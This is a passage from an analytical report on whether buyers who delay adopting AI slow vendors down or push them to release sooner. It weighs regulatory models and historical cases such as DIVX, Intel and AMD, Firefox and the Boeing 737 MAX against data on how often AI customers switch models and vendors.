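In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use and learning from the passage of time in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. It may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They found that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in.

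*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial. If it chooses a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

Both proposals need someone who can keep a technology at a limited scale and respond to evidence of public harm. Buyers who wait independently may also produce a slow rise in use, but none of them controls its overall pace. Applying these models to voluntary waiting therefore requires further argument, which none of the models tests.

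### Whose harm the delay reflects

One argument against assuming that slower adoption is safer is that buyers look first at their own losses, so how long they wait is a poor measure of the danger to others. A bank might spend a year checking an assistant that could give customers the wrong interest rate, while an advertising firm immediately adopts a system that floods the internet with fake reviews. Total use would be lower than if the bank had not waited, but the more harmful use would have gone ahead.

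Survey evidence suggests that some people hold back from using AI because they worry that it harms society. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed two waves of a British government survey from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents in total. About 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people worried about AI's effects on society, particularly on mental health and the environment. Worry about such risks was also among the strongest predictors of whether women used AI, and it predicted women's use better than men's.

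This survey is good evidence that users don't consider only themselves, although it cannot prove that worry caused the lower use. It covers personal use, where the person who worries is also the one who decides. In a company, an employee with the same worries may have no say in the purchase. Companies take more account of harm to outsiders when the law makes them pay for it. For example, a hospital that expects injured patients to sue has a reason to delay. In such cases, private caution would at least make the more dangerous uses come later.

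### Who goes first

Waiting by cautious buyers may also make early evidence misleading, because the first users are then the people least worried about risk, and everyone else learns from their experience. Suppose a companion chatbot seriously harms one in a thousand emotionally vulnerable users and nobody else. The chance of seeing no cases among the first 10,000 users would be below 1% if half of them were vulnerable, but 37% if vulnerable people mostly stayed away and made up only a tenth. Vulnerable people who had waited could then wrongly conclude that the chatbot was safe for them.

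The example assumes that the people who worry are also the ones at risk, but Stephany and Duszynski's survey does not establish this. They raise a related concern that groups who use AI less may have less influence over how it develops.

One counterargument is that enthusiasts make good testers. They use a system more heavily and in more unusual ways, so each of them is likely to find more faults, and cautious users avoid the early failures. This argument is convincing for faults that could affect anyone, such as errors in generated code, but much less so when the harm depends on who the user is. Enthusiasts also may not notice the harm their use does to other people.

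### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that customers can respond to a bad product by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and pressing for improvement, which he called voice. The two can work against each other. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts his explanation for the poor performance of Nigeria's railways. The businesses with the most reason to complain had switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most demanding critics. The managers of the state-subsidised railway did not much mind losing the revenue, so they felt little financial pressure to improve.

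Waiting buyers could have the same effect on AI. If the organisations that care most about safety stay away, vendors hear mainly from customers who care about speed and price. An absent buyer has no contract to cancel, no first-hand experience of the product's faults, and nothing to add to the public record of failures. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used language models to sort social media posts about AI into types of harm, found that such posts reveal problems that controlled tests miss. The paper states that it does not endorse ever-faster deployment.

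A buyer who has not signed can still influence a vendor that hopes to win its business, but only by saying what it wants. A government department that says which test results it needs before it will buy is using voice without having used the product. In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had treated complaining as taking time and effort, and leaving as generally taking neither. Waiting in silence takes even less effort than leaving, but the vendor then has to guess whether the buyer is worried about safety, put off by the price or not interested.

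Customers may also have influence when they cannot easily leave. Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people with limited means of exit have more reason to act together and complain. If so, locked-in customers may press hardest for repairs, even though their inability to leave weakens the penalty for a careless release. A buyer running a pilot has some influence through both complaint and exit, since it has seen the faults and can still leave. But it will mostly complain about faults that affect its own work, so people outside the contract would still need someone else to speak for them.

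## Evidence from earlier technologies

Customers in other industries have often delayed a purchase because they expected a better version or did not know which rival product would win. Some of these cases have enough data to show whether buyers waited, how sellers responded, or what happened to quality when sellers hurried. No single case documents every step from buyers waiting to sellers releasing a badly tested product, so the evidence for each step comes from a different industry.

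### DVD buyers and the DIVX announcement

The first DVD players went on sale in the United States in early 1997. On September 8, the electronics retailer Circuit City announced a rival system called DIVX. Its discs would cost $4 or $5 and stop playing 48 hours after the first viewing unless the owner paid again. DIVX players would play ordinary DVDs, but DVD players could not play DIVX discs. Several large film studios had promised to support DIVX, so anyone who bought a DVD player that autumn risked missing some of those studios' films.

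Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, used monthly sales of DVD players from April 1997 to June 2000 to test whether the DIVX announcement slowed adoption. They estimated how sales depended on price, the season, studio support and the share of popular films available on DVD. Sales from September to December 1997 were about 20% lower than those factors predicted. Studios release more films when more people own players, which could distort the estimate. To correct for this, Dranove and Gandal predicted prices and film availability from the numbers of video recorders, CD players and camcorders already in use. The estimated effect barely changed.

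The result is only suggestive, because it rests on four months of data and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. DVD sales had also been slow in the summer before the announcement, perhaps because shops had stocked up in April or because rumours of a rival were already circulating. The figures count deliveries to shops, so the dip could have come from cautious retailers rather than cautious shoppers. Internet forums provide more direct evidence of waiting. Many people who had not yet bought a player wrote that they would rather wait to see which format won, and some mentioned Betamax, the videocassette format that lost to VHS.

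Buyers' hesitation did not last. In January 1998 Circuit City demonstrated a DIVX prototype but said the national launch would have to wait until autumn, and fears of a format war faded. The company abandoned DIVX in June 1999. Dranove and Gandal found that the early announcement of DIVX had little or no effect on the supply of popular films on DVD, so there is no sign that studios held back or hurried because buyers were hesitating. They could not tell whether Circuit City announced DIVX early to make buyers wait, as models of pre-announcement predict, or was too optimistic.

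A household that bought a DVD player in 1997 would have been left with a nearly useless machine if the rival DIVX format had won. Customers who pay for AI as they use it risk much less, so news of a coming model should delay them much less than DIVX delayed DVD buyers.

### Processor makers and customers who keep old machines

The market for computer processors shows more clearly how sellers respond to customers who can wait for years. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) covers the years 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. A processor does not wear out, so its owner can keep it until a new one is much better. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements. Each company therefore had to compete with the chips people already owned as well as with its rival.

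In Goettler and Gordon's model, customers decide every quarter whether to buy a new chip or keep the old one, based partly on the improvements and price cuts they expect. Each firm sets its price and its research spending, which affects its chance of making its chip 20% better by the next quarter. The model has seven unknown quantities, such as how much customers will pay for speed. Goettler and Gordon chose values that made the simulated industry resemble the real one in prices, market shares, research spending and rate of improvement. They could then remove AMD from the simulation and calculate what Intel would have done alone.

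| Market | Quarters in which the best chip improves | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $194 |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 |
| Intel and AMD, ignoring future sales | 44.7% | $140 |
| Intel alone, ignoring future sales | 43.8% | $143 |

Innovation would have been 4.2% faster without AMD, which amounts to one extra 20% improvement in ten years. Intel could have charged more for each upgrade, and it would still have had to improve its chips to persuade owners to replace their old ones. But customers would have been $12 billion a year worse off, because the higher prices would have outweighed the benefit of faster chips.

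The last two rows of the table describe firms that set prices as if a sale today had no effect on sales tomorrow. A firm that looks ahead knows that a customer who does not buy this quarter may buy later, so it charges more and lets some customers wait. Higher margins make each improvement more profitable. With both firms in the market, looking ahead makes innovation 34% faster. It also reverses the effect of competition. When firms ignore future sales, innovation is slightly faster with both firms than with Intel alone, but when they look ahead, it is faster with Intel alone.

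Goettler and Gordon also varied how long a chip lasts. Firms innovate less when chips lose quality faster, whether the market has one firm or two. Owners of deteriorating chips come back to the market anyway, so firms have less need to tempt them with something better than they would if customers could comfortably keep the chips they have.

In the model, when many customers have held off buying for a long time and have old chips, two equally matched firms each innovate slightly more, because there are more sales to take from the rival. This small effect resembles the accelerator, in which contested demand pushes vendors to move faster. A monopolist facing the same customers innovates slightly less.

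Market growth matters more for AI. When more first-time buyers enter the market, two competing firms innovate faster, and with enough new buyers they innovate faster than a monopolist would. AI vendors have many first-time buyers, so the finding that Intel would have innovated faster without a competitor probably does not apply to them. The growth result also suggests that buyers who wait speed up competing firms if they are nearly ready to choose, but slow them down if they stay out of the market altogether.

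A simulation by Goettler and Gordon counts against the accelerator. When they reserved half of the market for Intel, so that AMD could compete only for the rest, innovation rose by 4.8%. Competing for fewer customers raised margins, and in this case higher margins did more for innovation than rivalry did.

All these results come from a model, because the number of firms never changed during the period. A formal statistical test rejects the model, a result Goettler and Gordon describe as typical for models of this kind. The model measures how fast chips improved, not how well the companies tested them. It also does not contradict the earlier theory that patient customers lead a monopolist to launch less often, because firms in the model can improve their products every quarter and do not choose launch dates.

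AI vendors mostly rent out access to their models, so their new models face much less competition from old ones. Intel could not take back a chip it had sold, but an AI vendor can withdraw an old model and force its users to move. By analogy with chips that wear out, this should weaken the vendor's incentive to improve its models. Models with published weights are the exception, because a company that has downloaded one can keep it indefinitely, like an old processor, and a vendor has to offer something clearly better to get that company to switch.

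### Firefox's switch to six-week releases

Faster improvement endangers users only if testing suffers. Until March 2011, Mozilla took about a year to produce each major version of its Firefox browser. It then began to release one every six weeks, partly because it was losing users to Google's Chrome, which already had a rapid schedule. Khomh, Adams and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, compared versions from before and after the switch, using automatic crash reports from 2010 and 2011 and the bug reports linked to them.

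After the switch, users reported about as many bugs per day as before, and the number of crashes per day did not change significantly. But Firefox typically crashed sooner, after running for about 6 minutes, compared with 11 minutes under the old schedule.

Mozilla fixed post-release bugs faster under the new schedule, in a median of 6 days from the bug report instead of 16. But it fixed a smaller share of the bugs found before release and of those found after. It had fixed at least half of the post-release bugs in almost every version under the old schedule, but did not reach half in any version under the new one. A Mozilla engineer explained that the harder bugs now moved to later releases. The faster median may therefore partly reflect which bugs Mozilla chose to fix.

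Quality may have held up as well as it did because each version still spent about 18 weeks in development and testing. Mozilla worked on several versions at once and moved each one through three test channels, the last of which had about ten million users. One engineer also said that developers had less reason to rush unfinished features into a release, because the next one was never far away. At a company that launches once a year, a feature that misses the date has to wait much longer.

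There is some evidence that testing became narrower. Khomh and colleagues summarise related work in which the number of volunteers running Firefox's manual system tests fell from more than a thousand to thirty. The smaller group ran fewer kinds of tests on fewer platforms, but tested those platforms more thoroughly.

The study supports the claim that losing customers to a rival can make a company ship more often, but its evidence that quality then falls is much weaker. Mozilla changed a lot else around the same time, and one engineer attributed the earlier crashes to changes in Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule. Only two of the six Mozilla employees the researchers contacted replied. The data also cover only bugs linked to crashes, so they would not include a security flaw that let an attacker steal passwords without crashing the browser.

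Some of Mozilla's business customers did want to wait, complaining that they no longer had time to check one version before the next arrived. Mozilla responded with an extended support release, which it maintained through nine regular release cycles, or about a year. Cautious customers could then update less often, but Mozilla kept its six-week schedule for everyone else. An AI vendor could likewise keep an older model available to hesitant businesses while releasing new ones to the public, in which case the businesses' caution would not slow the new releases.

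AI vendors can repair some faults faster than Mozilla did. A vendor that runs its own model can add a filter or restore an earlier version within hours, without asking users to install anything. But the vendor first has to learn of the fault, and bad advice does not trigger an automatic report the way a Firefox crash did.

### American Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

A large customer's choice changed Boeing's plans for the 737 MAX, a product that later killed people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the history. In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The following month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that the right response was probably a new small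 aircraft towards the end of the decade. He doubted that putting new engines on the existing 737 made business sense.

That spring, the head of American Airlines telephoned Boeing's chief executive. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years but was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing would have to offer a similar aircraft soon to keep American's business. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion to develop a new aircraft. In November 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 201 of the new model.

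The larger engines on Boeing's 737 MAX made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on a single sensor's reading, although the aircraft had two such sensors. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

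The committee concluded that competition with Airbus put Boeing under great financial pressure, and that Boeing's efforts to cut costs, keep the programme on schedule and avoid slowing the production line endangered passengers in several instances. But competition did not force Boeing to make MCAS depend on only one of the plane's two sensors. A Boeing engineer had questioned that choice in 2015, and after the crashes the company planned to use both. The committee also blamed false assumptions about how pilots would react, concealment by Boeing, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some current and former employees traced the company's focus on money to a merger in 1997, long before American's call.

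The report therefore supports the view that competition for a large buyer contributed to unsafe decisions, but it cannot show that the crashes would have been avoided without American's call. Its description of the call comes from the New York Times. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

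American was about to commit to a rival of Boeing, so it was not waiting strategically. But like a waiting buyer, it was free to take a large order elsewhere. Boeing's change of plans is consistent with the accelerator effect, although the FAA did not certify the aircraft until March 2017, about six years after the call.

The case also shows how little a buyer's caution can achieve when the vendor knows much more. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and its chief technical pilot talked one airline out of using it. Boeing also removed MCAS from the training manual, and an airline that did not know MCAS existed could hardly have made its order conditional on a safer version. Nor did Boeing tell airlines that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator,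 a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds.

In the United States, an AI vendor does not need a certificate like the FAA's to sell a model, so competitive pressure could affect users within weeks instead of years. Certification did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though, and a draft FAA review after the first crash still found that Boeing had complied with the rules.

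AI vendors can withdraw a hosted model much faster than airlines can replace a fleet, but this protects people only if the vendor acts. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

### Reactors and early commitment

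Buyers who commit early can create a different problem by settling on one design before anyone has properly tried the others. Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this happened with nuclear energy. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. The US Navy adopted the design early for its submarines and paid for much of its development, so when a civilian market appeared, manufacturers knew far more about light-water reactors than about alternatives such as gas-cooled ones. Each new order added to that experience, and by the time the alternatives were ready, light water was too well established to displace.

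Cowan described the light water reactor as a technology that many considered inferior. That judgement is hard to test because the alternatives never received as much investment, which might have revealed serious faults in them. Governments also shaped the outcome through military spending and national energy policy, so the case does not show what private buyers would have done on their own.

The case supports keeping options open, but it provides little evidence on whether waiting makes vendors launch sooner or later. Waiting alone would not have solved the problem, because if electricity companies had bought no reactors, manufacturers would still have gained no commercial experience with the alternatives. They would have learned more from small trials of several designs, similar to a buyer's pilots with several AI vendors.

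A nuclear power station runs for decades and cannot change its type of reactor, but a company can usually replace an AI model far sooner, so lock-in to a single model should be weaker. Lock-in to one method of building AI is a closer parallel. If nearly all the money and engineering experience go into one method, a safer alternative may never get enough of either to compete, even if every customer can still change vendors.

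## Usage data on switching and lock-in among AI models

If buyers could easily switch AI vendors, vendors would keep competing for them after they signed, and it would hardly matter whether a buyer had committed or waited. The available data suggest that buyers change models often but seldom drop a vendor. Vendors seem to lose market share mainly because rivals win more of the new work.

### Turnover on an open marketplace

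The most detailed usage data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on two sources. The first is OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different vendors and publishes each model's usage. The second is Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which supplied records of individual firms' use from July 2023 to June 2025. Both measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that vendors count to meter use of their models.

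On OpenRouter, the leading model typically kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of usage that month, up from about 30% in September. In February, none of them had been released yet. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in 2025. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) uses only OpenRouter data and again finds frequent turnover among both models and the companies that make them.

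OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one name in their software, which probably makes them the easiest buyers in the industry to win over. Many are young companies building apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage. A bank with a large, steady workload has little reason to pay OpenRouter's fee of about 5% and would more likely buy directly from the vendor. So OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily the average buyer switches.

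Even on OpenRouter, some users keep using the same model for months. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. They propose that users who need a difficult task done adopt the first model that can do it, then build their systems around that model. On this explanation, users who arrive later leave because they have not built around it.

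If that is right, it adds to the pressure on vendors to launch early. Buyers who hold out for a missing capability would go to the first vendor that offers it and then stay, so a vendor would gain a lot by launching a month before its rival. But the data record only broad categories of task for these users over those five months, and people who try a model in its first weeks may simply be more serious developers. The paper's authors work at either OpenRouter or Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in AI companies.

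### How much price matters

Demirer and colleagues estimated that models with published weights cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability. Closed models still accounted for 60% to 75% of OpenRouter's tokens for most of 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relation between price and usage across models, with a 10% lower price associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That comparison covers models of different quality, so it does not predict how usage would change if one vendor cut its prices.

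Demirer and colleagues got a much larger estimate, about 1.1% more usage for each 1% cut in price, by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Holding the model constant removes differences in quality, but it also removes most of what makes changing vendor difficult, so the estimate does not show how many customers would leave OpenAI for Google over price. Some of the movement between hosts also comes from OpenRouter's own software, which can choose the host automatically.

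Cheaper models gained a much larger share of usage in 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January to 23% in July. Yet weekly use of those models nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total weekly use grew from 7.5 to 58 trillion. The four companies' models accounted for about 17% of that growth. The fall in token share overstates the shift in spending, because tokens from open-weight models cost much less.

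### Where a new model's users come from

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines how the release of a new large language model affected the use of other models on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of rival models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, grew quickly with no visible drop in the use of comparable models, including Google's own. Fradkin interprets this to mean that the Claude release mostly moved Anthropic's existing customers to a newer product, while the Gemini release brought in new use.

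The later paper with Demirer found the same pattern for Claude 4 Sonnet. The evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro was less clear. Fradkin had seen no obvious effect on rivals from its early, rate-limited version, but over a longer period Gemini's share rose as demand for Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model levelled off.

These comparisons cover a few weeks around each launch, so they would miss a customer who needs two months to switch. They would also miss growth that a vendor loses to a rival. If a rival's launch attracts developers who would otherwise have picked Claude the next month, Anthropic loses their business even though Claude's usage doesn't fall. The evidence against large-scale poaching is therefore fairly good for the first weeks after a launch and poor after that.

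Old models also keep some of their users. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls this surprising on a platform where switching takes little effort. It suggests that testing a replacement may take more work than it appears to, that developers may have built their applications around one model, or that they may just prefer the older model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same persistence in request logs for open-weight models from late 2025.

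### Using several models

In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms put over 90% of their usage on a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation.

The Azure figures count models rather than vendors, and OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time. A firm that used a large and a small OpenAI model would count as having two, while a firm that used OpenAI's models through Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as having one. The rise from 25% to 50% is therefore weak evidence of how many firms could turn to a second vendor.

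Surveys of large companies give a much higher figure. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), a commentary published by Fortune in October, includes a chart that shows the share of enterprises running three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. Messer, a technology executive, supplied the chart himself. Its numbers match those in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which Andreessen Horowitz published in January, so they are not new evidence.

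The question in the January survey also covered model families "in testing or production", so the results include models that companies were only testing. Anthropic's models were in production at 44% of the companies, and in testing or production at 63%. The firm surveyed 100 executives at very large companies, chose them for their involvement with AI rather than at random, and has invested in OpenAI. Its 81% figure is probably a fair description of how many vendors and model types large companies that are enthusiastic about AI have tried.

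Trying a second vendor may matter more than that vendor's small share of usage suggests. A company that has put Claude through its security review and signed a data agreement with Anthropic has already done some of the work needed to leave OpenAI. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) describes companies that deliberately prepared to switch. JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves over 200,000 employees, so it could switch between outside models. Harvey, whose legal software originally ran only on OpenAI's models, added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025 after its tests found that different models were best at different legal tasks.

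### Changing vendor or just upgrading

Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between 30 June and 10 July 2025 and published the results on 31 July. In the preceding year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not switched models, and 11% had switched vendors. The 11% figure is widely repeated as the share of companies that changed their AI provider in a year. Costa repeats it in 2026 as describing "the past year", but it covers roughly mid-2024 to mid-2025, before the fall in the leading vendors' OpenRouter share.

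Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. The 11% figure represents about 17 of 150 people. The three answers add up to 100%, so there is no obvious answer for a company that kept its old vendor but gave its new projects to another, which may well be the most common way for a vendor to lose market share.

The same report found that OpenAI's share of enterprise usage fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%. Its share could fall this far even with so few companies switching because the market was growing very fast. Menlo estimated that spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. A vendor that started with half of the $3.5 billion, kept all of it and won none of the new spending would have ended with 21% of the market.

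A more recent survey supports this. According to SaaStr, a site about the software business, Enterprise Technology Research asked roughly 500 respondents which models their companies used and planned to keep using. The share naming Claude rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from a peak of 62% in September 2025 to 56%. Unless a similar number of other companies adopted OpenAI's models at the same time, most of the companies that adopted Claude did not drop OpenAI.

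Users can switch models often while staying with the same vendor. Menlo Ventures reported that within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. A usage ranking would show this as one leading model displacing another, even though Anthropic kept the customers.

### What a change of model costs

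In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. For 45%, the new model did worse, and the company either reworked the application or went back to the old model.

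Respondents chose to take part in the survey and may be unusually interested in the problem. The results may also understate how hard it is to swap models, because companies that expected a very difficult swap may not have attempted one. Respondents were not asked whether the new model came from a new vendor, so the figures include ordinary upgrades.

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur say that switching between models has minimal cost because routing software can send a request to any vendor. This is true of connecting to a different model, but most of the cost that VentureBeat's respondents reported must come from other work, since they were asked about work beyond changing the model.

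Some lock-in comes from prompts, the written instructions given to a model for a task. Engineers adjust prompts until they work well with one model, but another model may respond to them differently. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model version, and a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure and a collection of tests.

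A company also has to check whether the new model is good enough at the company's own tasks, because a better overall score doesn't guarantee this. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models question by question, repeating the questions to separate real changes from chance. Even when the new version scored better overall, it did reliably worse than the old one on up to 8.3% of the test questions. A bank's assistant could improve on most questions but begin to misstate overdraft fees, so the bank would have to test for such errors before customers used the new version.

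The amount of rewriting depends on how much the company has built around the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined the code changes in open-source applications whose developers moved to a new model. The medians were:

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents that use tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from stored documents | 7 | 155 |
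| Fine-tuned models | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a company's own examples, and that work does not carry over to a replacement model. PayPal's head of AI product told VentureBeat that the company decided to do less fine-tuning partly for this reason. Prompt-only applications made up 78% of the sample, so most of these projects were easy to change. But the table counts only edits, and a six-line edit to a bank's customer-service system may still need weeks of testing.

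Agents carry out tasks in several steps and depend on a harness, the code that gives the model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. Messer compares a vendor's harness to Oracle's proprietary database language. Oracle's customers could in principle move their data, but they had written years of business logic in a language that ran only on Oracle's products. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard, makes it easier to connect the same tools to different models. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the protocol solves only part of the problem, because login systems, the choice of model and the memory an agent builds up can remain tied to the vendor.

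Stored history can also make switching vendors more expensive, though only briefly. Vendors charge much less to reuse long text they have recently processed. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending a 200,000-token history to a new vendor cost about 26 times as much as reusing it with the old one. But the new vendor charged 44% less than the old one would have charged to process the same history from scratch. Customers who switch lose the reuse discount, but can start getting one from the new vendor after the first request.

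Beyond any software changes, each additional vendor requires another security review and another agreement on how it may use the company's data. Contracts with a minimum spend can make leaving expensive even when the engineering is easy. Employees also get used to one product. Narayanan and Kapur cite the users who objected so strongly to losing GPT-4o, an older model whose tone they liked, that OpenAI brought it back.

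### Leverage after signing

A committed buyer influences its vendor most through work it has not yet assigned. The large companies in Wang and colleagues' survey spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models and expected to spend about $11.6 million the next year. If they had left all existing work in place, about 40% of the next year's spending would still have been open to any vendor. In practice, some of that would go to the existing vendor by default, so 40% is an upper limit on the share vendors competed for without buyers moving existing work.

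Existing work is harder to move, but a delay of weeks or months is short compared with the life of most business systems. In the earlier example from Bashir and colleagues' model, an unsafe developer did better than a safe one only if its customer stayed for about three quarters of the relationship. A company that took two months to leave a vendor it might have used for three years would stay for about 6% of that time. The engineering work alone therefore delays a switch by much too little to cancel the penalty for a careless release, provided that the buyer notices the problem and cares enough to leave.

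Vendors also regularly give customers an occasion to leave by retiring old models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen AI products that has to replace a model roughly every 12 months for this reason. A committed buyer can therefore postpone an upgrade, but not for long. Since the buyer has to rewrite prompts and repeat tests anyway, only the extra work of moving to a rival ties it to the vendor. If an upgrade takes six weeks and a change of vendor takes eight, the extra work is two weeks. This difference would be the best single measure of lock-in at the model level, but it can't be calculated from VentureBeat's survey.

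Switching also requires the rival to have enough computing capacity for new customers. Taboga notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had to pause new subscriptions soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. But buyers can accept a lot of inconvenience if the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

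It is less clear that this leverage favours safety. Menlo Ventures concluded in 2025 that companies switch for performance, which rewards a vendor for releasing a better model sooner. In its 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, the most common reason for moving to a new model was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). "Security and safety" could mean either protecting a company's own data or testing models for dangerous capabilities. OpenRouter's usage figures do not record why users left a model.

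### Whether lock-in is a reason to wait

For most current uses, the cost of changing models gives a buyer little reason to wait. In an invented example, an AI system would save a firm $500,000 a year, and moving it to another vendor would take three engineers six weeks and cost $72,000. Even if the firm knew it would have to move after a year, waiting would lose it $500,000 in savings to avoid a $72,000 expense. The engineering cost would have to be several times larger to change that result. A contract that required the firm to spend $1 million a year for three years would give it more reason to wait, because the firm would still owe $2 million if a much better vendor appeared after the first year.

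This also limits the effect of waiting on vendors. A buyer that signs up on pay-as-you-go terms remains partly contested, because rivals can compete for its next project and the buyer reviews its existing work when the model is retired. Waiting therefore adds less to contested demand than theories of lock-in suggest, so the accelerator should be weaker for these buyers. The vendor still loses the revenue it would have earned in the meantime, which is the first step of the brake.

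The decision matters more when the buyer would be handing over something it could not easily take back. Narayanan and Kapur expect vendors to create this situation by selling agents that work alongside every team in a company and gradually absorb its unwritten knowledge. They compare such an agent to an employee the company can't fire. This is still a forecast, and they are unsure how long several of the vendors' methods of keeping customers will work. A firm considering such an agent could reasonably wait until the vendor agreed to let it export the agent's memory, or run a pilot that kept the memory on the firm's own servers.

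## Surveys and contracts: why buyers hold back and what they demand

Only a quarter of American businesses report using AI, but most of the rest do not seem to be waiting strategically. Non-users mostly say that AI does not apply to their work or that they lack the skills for it. Vendors cannot change these reasons by testing a model for longer. Buyers who negotiate with vendors have mostly asked for lower prices, protection of their own data and an easy way to leave.

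### Who is still undecided

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In the latest results reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0% of establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it in six months. The 28.2% includes current users, because the Bureau asks all businesses whether they will be using AI in six months, so the expected net increase is only about three percentage points. The article mistakenly presents the 28.2% as additional businesses.

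Businesses may be underestimating how much they will use AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that adoption in mid-2025 matched what firms had planned at the start of that year, but current use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months ago. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Many businesses that were not using AI last winter have therefore started since.

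The Bureau defines use broadly, counting a business if it used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the question covered only the production of goods or services, so older figures are much lower. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with a presidential order. The new wording may affect the newest answers.

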